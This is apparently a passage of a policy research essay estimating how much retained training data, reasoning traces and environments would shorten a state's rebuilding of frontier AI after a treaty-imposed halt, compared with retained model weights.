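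These sums are small next to the cost of computing. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026 at about $19 billion. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that training on a single task costs $480 per run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Using the task in five runs would cost $2,400, more than the price of most tasks. Mechanize sells environments and has an interest in making them look cheap by comparison, but even with a retained environment, the rebuilding state would still have to pay for the attempts. It would save only the cost of buying or building the task again.

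Companies buy an environment once and reuse it for later models, as Kourabi and Patel point out, so their stock of environments grows with each generation. American and Chinese stocks probably differ in size. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel judged that most Chinese laboratories were at an early stage with reinforcement learning, and that Alibaba's Qwen team spent only about 5% as much computing on post-training as on pretraining. They also believed that the American supplier Surge was selling to the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. If this is still true, a rule that let both countries keep their environments would favour the United States.

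Spending on human experts is easier to see, because a few suppliers handle much of it. The largest include Surge and Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to produce training data. Mercor's customers paid it $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 70% more than in all of 2025, according to the investment research firm Sacra. By June its sales were running at $2 billion a year. The experts, who work as contractors, receive 60 to 70% of what customers pay, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*.

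Some companies use their own staff to produce training data. Meta assigned engineers in a 6,500-person unit to label data, which led to what *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) calls an open revolt. In April 2026 it had also begun recording employees' activity at work in detail as training material. Meta paused that programme in June after the recordings became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026).

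### The Mercor breach

A theft in spring 2026 gave some idea of how much companies fear losing such data to a competitor. On 27 March, hackers published altered versions of LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to AI services. These collected passwords and access keys from the computers that ran them. Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected.

The hackers claimed to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) uses court filings and the hackers' statements to break this down into 939 gigabytes of program code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The theft may also have exposed how Mercor's customers select data, instruct labellers and plan their training. Reports that the material included customers' datasets and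 secret projects were unconfirmed, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The samples the hackers published appeared to be workplace messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

Training data could have been lost even though the listed items account for the full four terabytes. A million preference records would make up about a thousandth of that total and could easily be included in one of the larger items.

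Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and a spokesman confirmed the pause and an investigation, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI investigated without pausing its projects. Anthropic declined to comment and remained a customer. By July, Mercor was calling the effect of the breach "very limited", and its sales had doubled in four months.

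Meta's reaction suggests that it valued its methods enough to accept some disruption to protect them. But leaving was easier for Meta than for the others, since it owned a large stake in Scale AI, a rival supplier, and it may simply have lost confidence in Mercor's security. It is also unclear how much a competitor could have gained, because a labelling guide would show what Meta was trying to teach its models, but the competitor would still need the finished examples and a model to train on them. The original owner, rebuilding after a halt, would have all three, so the files are probably worth more to it than to a competitor.

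### Web text that a model has rewritten

Synthetic data is training data that a model has written. It includes two very different kinds of text: reworded web text, and a strong model's own answers and reasoning.

A developer can get more training value from a source by having a model rewrite it, for example by turning a rambling forum post into an encyclopaedia entry or a list of questions and answers, and adding the result to the corpus. The Chinese company Moonshot tested this for its Kimi K2 model (Kimi Team, 2025, *Kimi K2*). A model trained on the same text ten times scored 23.8% on a test of short factual questions, while one trained once on each of ten different rewordings scored 28.9%.

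The facts in rewritten text come from the original page, so the model that rewrites it need not be very capable. In *BeyondWeb*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) found that a model with about 3 billion parameters did nearly as well as a larger one. Anyone can download models of that size. Keeping rewritten text therefore saves the computing needed to produce it again, but preserves little that was specific to a deleted frontier model.

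### Saved answers and reasoning traces

Saved answers are different because the strong model itself wrote them. A modern model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers. This record, called a reasoning trace, often runs to thousands of tokens in which the model tries an approach, notices an error and starts again. A second model that trains on enough traces learns to work in the same way. Developers call this distillation, and it works even if the first model no longer exists.

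The best-documented test is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek trained an intermediate version by reinforcement learning, had it answer many questions, and kept about 600,000 correct answers with readable reasoning. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other general tasks. It then trained its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on the 800,000 samples instead of continuing from the intermediate version.

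This is close to a small-scale reconstitution, because the restarted model had only the samples to learn from. The version of the paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 gives scores for each stage. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, the intermediate version scored 74.0%. The restarted model scored 78.1%, and reached 79.8% after a final round of reinforcement learning. On a set of programming problems, the three scores were 63.5%, 64.6% and 65.9%. The saved samples transferred essentially all of the intermediate version's measured ability to a pretrained model of the same size.

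DeepSeek also trained six smaller models from other families on the samples, without reinforcement learning. In the table, GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion, trained on the samples | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
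| Qwen, 32 billion, trained on the samples | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, 14 billion, trained on the samples | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion, trained on the samples | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion, trained on the samples | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, trained on the samples | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

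The last row gives the most useful comparison. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning but without the samples, and it scored 25.6 points lower on the AIME than the same model trained on them. For a developer with a modest model, the stronger model's saved outputs were more useful than a long training run of its own.

A standard version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scores about 27% on this AIME and 49% on GPQA Diamond. Training on the samples closed about 86% of the gap between these scores and R1's in mathematics, but only 58% in science. Science questions depend more on facts, which a model mostly learns in pretraining.

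Such training needs very little compute. If a sample averages 5,000 tokens, the 800,000 samples contain 4 billion tokens and take up about 16 gigabytes. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for two passes takes about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the approval threshold of 10^22 in MIRI's draft treaty. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft would not require to be declared, could finish in about three days.

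This most directly affects the September proposal, which would have everyone restart from the best public models. A company with saved traces from its deleted model could train a public model on them within days, much as DeepSeek did with Qwen and Llama. It would regain only part of the six to eight months that the proposal counts on, and how much would depend on which tasks the traces covered.

The computing saved by having the traces depends on how much the reinforcement learning used. For R1, reinforcement learning and generating the samples together took only about 147,000 chip-hours, around 5% of what training DeepSeek-V3 took. A large cluster could repeat that work in a few hours. The saving would be much greater for the leading models of 2026, whose developers have scaled up reinforcement learning and train on far longer tasks. Mechanize expects a single attempt at a task to take about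 half a million tokens. At that length, 800,000 traces would still take up only 1.6 terabytes.

Results from 2026 extend the finding from school mathematics to practical software work. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI trained a 32-billion-parameter model on saved sessions of a larger open model, GLM-4.6, working on software. The smaller model, trained without reinforcement learning, solved about half of the 500 real software faults in SWE-bench Verified. Shen and colleagues estimate that reaching the same performance with reinforcement learning would have cost 26 times as much.

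Kourabi and Patel report that leading laboratories routinely save the logs of training runs and use them to train later models. According to Barber and Denain, developers particularly favour this method when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. One supplier told them that laboratories behind the leaders tend to prefer it to reinforcement learning, which is harder to run at scale. A state whose research teams had dispersed during a long halt might prefer it for the same reason.

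Customers also hold copies of model outputs in their chat histories and files. In September 2026, American companies warned the authorities about foreign competitors that distil their models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that buying other people's saved conversations is especially hard to stop. Customers' copies are usually less useful than the developer's own because several leading companies show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning.

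Saved outputs may not preserve a model's general ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but stricter tests showed that they had mostly copied its confident style and had improved little on tasks the saved answers didn't cover. Reasoning traces seem to transfer more ability than short answers do because they include the method, but they probably wouldn't help much with tasks the deleted model was never asked to do, such as designing a chip.

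The strongest model also isn't always the best source of training data. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on reasoning data for *OpenThoughts* and found that models learned more from QwQ-32B's traces than from R1's, although R1 scored higher on most tests. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.2 million QwQ-32B traces, beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size by 15 points on the 2025 AIME. A deleted model's stored traces may therefore improve on those from public models by less than the gap in test scores suggests.

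### Training on a thousand examples

Some experiments have greatly changed a model's behavior with far fewer examples. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers, without any preference data. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that the examples mainly teach it a style of answering.

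Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found something similar for reasoning in *s1*. They chose 1,000 difficult, varied and well-written questions from about 59,000, and collected a reasoning trace for each from one of Google's Gemini models. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when they made it reason for longer. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, one more correct answer out of 30 than the 50.0% from the chosen 1,000. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%, which shows that much of the value came from the choice of examples.

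Later work has qualified these results. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that performance on mathematics, coding and other tasks with measurable answers keeps rising with the number of examples, following a power law. Judges who compare answers by general impression can miss this improvement. The million-trace result from *OpenThoughts* also suggests that performance keeps rising with more examples, at least for small models.

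The gains also depend heavily on what the model has already learned. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5, the model family that Muennighoff and colleagues used, on 18 trillion tokens. A thousand traces of 5,000 tokens each add up to 5 million tokens, less than a millionth of that, and could hardly teach a model mathematics by themselves. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model's answers at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers, while models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Much of the ability must already have been in the Qwen model, and almost any further training brought it out.

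In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the pretrained model matters. They trained two Qwen models of the same size, one a generation older, on the same 817 examples. The newer model scored about 57% on the AIME and the older one about 10%. A few megabytes of well-chosen traces, which would fall below most size limits, could therefore be valuable to a state that also had a strong pretrained model, whether its own or a public one. A state without one would have to pretrain it first.

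## How much capability comes from better data

A stored corpus matters to an agreement only if a model trained on it is much better than one trained on data a rebuilding state could find elsewhere. Researchers usually express this advantage as the amount of computation it saves.

### Compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is the factor by which an improvement reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a model pretrained on an old corpus with 8 × 10^23 FLOP answers 60% of a set of test questions correctly, and a model of the same design reaches 60% with 2 × 10^23 FLOP on a better corpus. The better corpus has a multiplier of four. If the developer used the full 8 × 10^23 FLOP on the better corpus, the model would be as good as one trained on the old corpus with 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about what DeepSeek-V3 took. The 8 × 10^23 FLOP run would still be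 below the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty.

The last step assumes that the multiplier is the same in a large run as in a small one, which is often wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat it as a function of the computation used. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some level, the new method needs

C / f(C)

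where f(C) is the multiplier at that size. Researchers call an improvement scale-dependent if f changes with C. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the invented example of a method that saves a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. Anyone who tested it only on small models would think it barely worth using. Data filtering may behave the opposite way, with large gains in small tests and smaller ones at the frontier.

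### Separating data from recipes

To measure how much data contributes to a model's capability, an experimenter has to change the training corpus and keep the recipe the same. The recipe consists of the network's design, the rule for adjusting its weights, and settings such as the size of each adjustment.

DataComp-LM, a 2024 project by Li and colleagues, kept the training code fixed and varied only the text. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary of the results, most older web corpora were within a factor of three of one another in runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, while Li's best corpus gave a tenfold gain. A developer who picked an older ready-made corpus at random would therefore have lost fairly little compared with picking another, but a lot compared with selecting the data carefully.

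DataComp-LM kept the training recipe fixed, so it could not show whether data or recipes had improved faster. An essay from August 2025 argued that data had. Forecasters commonly divide AI progress into computing power and "algorithmic progress", which is defined as whatever computing power does not explain. The essay objected that this remainder also includes better data, which probably accounts for a large part of it. Its main example was that Alibaba's Qwen3 open models perform far better than Meta's much older Llama 2 open models, despite having nearly the same design and training method. It attributed the difference to Qwen3's larger corpus, which contains a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks test.

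That comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data. Training a model of the same size on a larger corpus also takes more computation, so some of Qwen3's advantage comes from compute. The author admitted to arguing from experience without detailed evidence, and made exceptions for reinforcement learning and a few other methods. The author also proposed a proper test, training models with old and new recipes on old and new corpora using the same amount of computation.

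### Seven recipes and seven corpora

An experiment published in September 2026 did almost exactly that at a small scale. The experimenters picked one published recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to the one used for OLMo 2, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models. The oldest corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web text much like GPT-2's training data. The newest was UltraFineWeb, whose developers chose text with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

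The researchers trained models with five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, they tried several model sizes to find the best split between parameters and tokens, and they adjusted the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. All the models used the same tokenizer and maximum text length.

The experimenters scored models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests that are mostly multiple-choice, and calculated how much less computation a model needed with a newer corpus or recipe to match the score reached with the oldest. Error in predicting the next token would have been a poor measure because some corpora are easier to predict than others.

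| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

The 15 follows from compounding the yearly rate over six years.

The experimenters separately trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They fitted a formula in which each corpus and each recipe adds a fixed number of points to the score. The formula explained 88% of the variation in scores. The remaining 12% includes noise, because they trained each combination only once.

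The result suggests that an old corpus would still help a state that rebuilt after a five-year halt, even though the state would probably use a different recipe from the one the corpus was meant for.

How much a newer corpus would help is less clear, because the gains from the corpus and the recipe seem to overlap. If they were independent, the multipliers would combine to 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44, but the newest corpus and recipe together gave only about 15. A developer who already had the 2025 recipe would therefore gain roughly a factor of four from the newer corpus instead of twelve. The 88% doesn't rule out this overlap, because a simple formula can fit most of a grid well and still overestimate the result of combining the best corpus with the best recipe, which is the combination that matters for rebuilding. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar overlap among improvements to recipes.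 The individual gains multiplied to 21.7, but all the changes together gave 7.9.

Some results also depended on the choice of tests. The Pile, a corpus that mixes 22 sources including medical papers, patents, program code and parliamentary debates, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The experimenters think its specialised text helped little with everyday multiple-choice questions. The Pile might well have done better than OpenWebText on a coding test. Developers chose text for the newest corpora partly because it raised scores on tests of this kind, so the twelvefold gain may overstate the improvement in anything the tests don't measure.

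The largest models in the experiment were tiny by current standards. A budget of 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, and is a hundred-thousandth of the limit in MIRI's draft. The experimenters warn that tests at this size may understate the benefit of recipes, since much of the research on them has gone into making large runs possible. For example, a change that keeps a run on 100,000 chips from breaking down saves no compute in a small run that wouldn't have broken down anyway.

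Testing at small scale also misses part of the value of data. OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens were enough for models of this size, but a developer training on 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat them more than 1,600 times. Earlier research found that the benefit of repeating text starts to fade after about four passes. The 2019 corpus would therefore be unusable at the frontier, and no multiplier could sensibly express the difference.

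The experiment also left out synthetic data and material from human experts. Most of its corpora are different selections from the same Common Crawl pages, so it measured how much developers gained by choosing better data from a mostly fixed supply. A company's stored private material might produce a larger or smaller gain.

### Filtering in larger runs

The experimenters give two reasons why careful selection may matter less for large models. First, a small model has so little capacity that poor text crowds out useful text, while a large one has room for both. Second, developers of frontier models train on up to 100 times more tokens than would make the best use of their computing budget, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. If they filtered as strictly as the makers of small models do, they would have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times.

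*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes this reversal in models trained on image-caption pairs. With short training, models did best when trained on only the 10 to 20% of pairs that scored highest for quality, and worst when trained on the top 40%. With twenty times as much training, the order was reversed.

For text, the point where unfiltered data overtakes filtered data seems a long way off. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that this eventually happened in experiments with small pools of web text, but that larger pools required more training. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens before unfiltered text beat text selected by a standard set of rule-based filters, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extrapolating to the pool of 240 trillion tokens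 that Li and colleagues used puts the crossing point near 10^30 FLOP, which is about 2,000 times the largest pretraining run the paper cites and a million times the limit in MIRI's draft.

This is a very long extrapolation, and it covers fairly loose filters, which keep 13% of the text. Stricter filters may reach their limits sooner. Li's best corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, which is already too few to train a trillion-parameter model compute-efficiently. Filtering probably still matters at the frontier, but developers likely relax their filters as training runs grow, so the amount of usable text becomes more important relative to fine selection.

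An agreement that capped the size of training runs would have the opposite effect. Developers who could not use more computation would have strong reason to filter their text strictly, and a well-filtered corpus would be worth more to them than to a company that could train at any size.

### Gains that come with scale

Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and found that most had increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. Nothing they could measure at that size came close to explaining the 22,000-fold gain.

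They then compared two designs across a range of sizes: the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and was common before 2017, and the transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending the trend to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives the following breakdown.

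| Improvement | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Better division of computation between parameters and tokens | 3.7 |
| All other improvements included | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. (The other experiment also gave 88%, by coincidence.) If the breakdown is right, most of the progress that looked like a steady flow of inventions came from two large ones, whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips.

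The breakdown contradicts the September experiment less than it seems to. That experiment starts from 2019, when GPT-2 was already a transformer, and it used the best split between parameters and tokens for every run, including those with the old recipes. Both of the gains that dominate the longer history were therefore present from the start. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets. They estimated that data contributed at most a threefold gain, called that estimate highly uncertain, and left it out of their total. That total, 3,360, is also about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data could explain some of the difference. In a revised version of their paper, they acknowledge that newer corpora such as UltraFineWeb might have a larger effect.

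Another weakness of the account is that the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. Epoch AI objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their trends across about five orders of magnitude, and that scale-dependence might look different in larger runs. On the other hand, they may have underestimated some scale-dependent gains. They assign a fixed gain of two times to the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Forethought cites two other estimates, 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and 20 times at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain grows with the size of the run.

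For reconstitution, though, how much an improvement contributed historically matters less than whether it could be lost. The transformer and the rule for dividing computation between parameters and tokens are in textbooks and free software, so a state that deleted all its own files would still start with both. Deletion could remove a company's unpublished corpus and any unpublished recipe.

Forethought concludes that if most gains depend on scale, a fixed limit on the size of training runs would slow algorithmic progress more than past trends suggest, and a ban on research would be less necessary. Better data would then probably account for a larger share of any progress that continued under the limit.

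### Estimates for the whole field

Estimates of progress across many models are higher than the rates from either experiment, but they don't separate the effects of data and recipes. The main estimates collected by Epoch AI range from 3-fold to 16-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale, gives a central estimate of 6-fold. The margins of error across all the estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The estimates are uncertain partly because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, and one common statistical method assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time.

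The September experiment's estimate of 1.57-fold a year is far below most of these figures. The researchers attribute the difference partly to improvements that help only in larger runs and partly to the kinds of data they left out.

Epoch AI guesses that the gain is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At 10-fold, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold gain, which is hard to explain when the two models' recipes look fairly similar. Epoch AI explains it by a mixture of better data and scale-dependent improvements, but is not convinced that the numbers add up for either. It leans towards data as the reason for the most recent gains, because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

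Synthetic data make the multiplier even harder to calculate. DistilBERT, an early small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's measured ability and took 3% as much computation to train. That looks like a multiplier of more than 30, but the figure excludes the computation used to train the larger model. Excluding it is correct for a state with saved outputs from a deleted model, because that computation has already been done. In this case, the multiplier could be much higher for a rebuilding state than for a company starting from nothing.

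In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures their error in predicting text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to a detailed Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

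The Chinese account contrasts algorithmic progress with the computation in a single training run and has no separate category for data. Epoch AI notes that people in the field, including its own writer, commonly use "algorithmic progress" to mean better algorithms and better data together. Kaplan probably uses it in that broad sense too. If so, his statement is good evidence that something other than computation drove Anthropic's progress, but it gives no indication of how much of that progress came from data.

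Pretraining experiments miss the capability gained in post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same published pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability and GPT-4o scored 127. The difference in scores came from post-training. Scores also rose from 130 to 140.5 across three successive Claude Sonnet models with no change in loss. The twelvefold gain and the DataComp-LM results don't measure the value of the environments, preference data and reasoning traces behind such improvements.

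The balance between data and recipes may also have shifted since 2025. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A split measured on corpora from 2019 to 2025 may not apply to whatever caused this acceleration.

### From computation to time

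None of these multipliers directly compares a company's private corpus with the best public one, which is the comparison a negotiator would want. The twelvefold gain is the difference between public corpora of 2019 and 2025, but a state that had destroyed its data could download the best public corpus available when it decided to rebuild. It would lose the advantage of its private corpus over that public one, which nobody outside the companies has measured. The DataComp-LM results suggest that this advantage could be a factor of several, since one well-chosen corpus was worth ten times the baseline while most others were within a factor of three of each other. However, the largest gain in those results came from an open project.

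Suppose a company's best model took 10^26 FLOP to train. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 H100s could repeat the run in about twelve days under ideal conditions. The table shows how much longer the run would take on a worse corpus, for three possible values of the lost multiplier.

| Chips available | Run on the stored corpus | Added time if the corpus was worth a factor of 1.5 | Factor of 4 | Factor of 10 |
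|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 12 days | 6 days | 36 days | 108 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 120 days | 60 days | 1 year | 3 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 3.3 years | 1.6 years | 10 years | 30 years |

A corpus worth a factor of 4 could thus save about five weeks or ten years of training, depending on the number of chips. A state with all its chips intact could make up for mediocre data by training for longer, but a state with few chips, or with a hidden cluster, could not. Limits on chips and limits on data would therefore reinforce each other. If a cap on the size of each run were strictly enforced, a state could not compensate by training for longer, and it would have a weaker model until it found better data.

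The larger figures in the table are upper limits that no competent developer would reach. A company facing an extra year of training would spend a few months improving its corpus instead, so a stored corpus can't save much more time than building a replacement of similar quality would take. A compute multiplier also leaves out the staff, waiting and failed experiments that went into the corpus. For a developer with plenty of chips, repeating that work could easily take longer than the extra training.

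## Keeping the data compared with keeping the weights

A company that kept the weights of its best model can load them onto chips and have the old capability back the same day, while one that kept only its data must train a model first. "Data" here means the corpus, the pipeline with its record of experiments, and the post-training data. Suppose four companies had equally good models before a halt, and each kept something different.

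| What the company kept | To regain the old capability | To go beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and data | Load the weights | Train the old model further, or pretrain a better one on the old corpus plus new material |
| Weights only | Load the weights | Train the old model further on new tasks; find a new corpus before pretraining a successor |
| Data only | Pretrain and post-train a model | Same as for a company with both, once training is finished |
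| Neither | Gather data and rebuild the pipeline, then pretrain and post-train; or improve a public model | Find better data than before, or a better recipe |

A company that keeps only its weights can still post-train the old model on new tasks immediately, which can add a good deal of capability, as the step from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o1 showed. It can also use the old model to rate web pages and write reasoning traces for a successor. It needs its old corpus only if it wants to pretrain a new model from scratch.

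Weights work only in the network design that produced them, whereas a company that keeps its training data can use it to train any design. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model with a new design. Its developers kept Olmo 3's training set-up as closely as they could and reused its mid-training data, the selected text for the last part of pretraining. The new model matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer tokens, and its error in predicting web text with 35% fewer. If such a design appeared during a halt and the savings held for larger models, a company with its data could match its old model with perhaps half the training, or surpass it by training for the full time.

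A company that kept neither its weights nor its data could download the best public model, which is six to eight months behind the leaders according to the September proposal. Stored weights or data are valuable only if they help the company close that gap faster than it could without them.

### How long training would take

Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, the ones that work on each token, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 can do about 990 teraFLOP (990 × 10^12 FLOP) per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a large run might use 40% of that. The speed of 10,000 H100s, or of other chips with the same total power, is then

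10,000 × 0.4 × 990 × 10^12 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

and the run takes about 2.3 million seconds, or 26 days. The table repeats the calculation for other clusters and for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took. The smallest cluster is the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave undeclared.

| H100-equivalents | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
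| 16 | 45 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 263 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 26 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 2.6 days | 29 days |

The earlier estimate of 120 days for 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips was based on faster low-precision arithmetic and chips working at half their peak speed.

A cluster of 10,000 chips is small by current standards. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading developers together hold less than half of the world's AI computing power. A government in a hurry could therefore requisition chips from many other owners, if the agreement had left those chips working.

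Real projects take longer than the final run. Ettinger and colleagues report that the first phase of pretraining for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024. By the rule of thumb, the GPUs averaged only about 30% of their peak speed, including interruptions. All of pretraining took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine more, because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. The last reinforcement learning runs took five days, at least one of which was lost to unstable hardware. After the release, the team continued its best run for another 21 days.

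Post-training therefore added between 19% and 64% to the pretraining time. The next table applies those percentages to the two examples on 10,000 chips and includes time for one pretraining run that the company abandons halfway.

| Step | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at 40% of peak speed | 26 days | 292 days |
| Extra time at 30% of peak speed | 9 days | 98 days |
| One run abandoned halfway | 18 days | 195 days |
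| Post-training | 7–22 days | 75–249 days |
| Total | 60–75 days | 660–834 days |

The allowance for a failed run is a guess, and a company that had kept its settings and logs would probably waste less time. Post-training might take a larger share for a 2026 model, since developers now use far more reinforcement learning. With 100,000 chips, the pretraining steps would take a tenth as long. Post-training would speed up less, because a model needs a certain amount of time to work through a long task no matter how many chips are available.

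### Does data matter as much as weights?

A negotiator could argue that an agreement should treat data and weights alike, because the slowest missing ingredient sets the rebuilding time. If a state has its chips, training takes weeks or months, but assembling the data again takes longer. A state that had lost both its data and its weights would therefore spend most of the rebuilding time assembling data.

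Retained training data can help a state recover an old capability sooner only if no copy of the weights survives. Suppose assembling a new corpus takes six months and training takes two and a half. Deleting only the data causes no delay, because the weights still work. Deleting only the weights delays the state by two and a half months. Deleting both delays it by eight and a half months if it assembles the corpus and then trains, so keeping the data would save six months.

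**The slowest ingredient sets the time.** This is true of work that different people can do side by side, such as building a data centre, hiring researchers and gathering text. Training comes afterwards and adds its own time:

rebuilding time = longest of (chips, staff, data) + training

This formula still overstates the delay, since training can begin before the data are complete. A developer could start on public web text while its staff prepared better material for the end of the run. *Olmo Hybrid* used 100 billion tokens in each mid-training run, less than 2% of the 5.5 trillion in Olmo 3's main phase. In the 10^26 FLOP example, the staff would have most of a year to prepare this material. The model might be somewhat worse for having trained on public text early on, but the missing corpus would cause much less delay than the formula implies.

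A state could also replace its data before it decided to rebuild. Gathering and filtering text takes little computing power, and MIRI's draft doesn't forbid holding a corpus, although its research ban might cover designing better filters. A state that deleted its corpus in the first year of a halt and legally assembled another by the third could then rebuild as quickly as one that had never deleted anything. Deletion therefore delays rebuilding for long only if the agreement also restricts collecting the data again.

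Training takes weeks or months, depending on the size of the model and the number of chips. If building a new corpus takes six months, the smaller example run takes longer than that only on fewer than about 1,400 chips, and the larger run only on fewer than about 16,000. With 10,000 chips, a state would therefore wait mainly for data if it wanted the smaller model and mainly for training if it wanted the larger one. The more chips a state has kept, the more its lost data matter relative to its lost weights.

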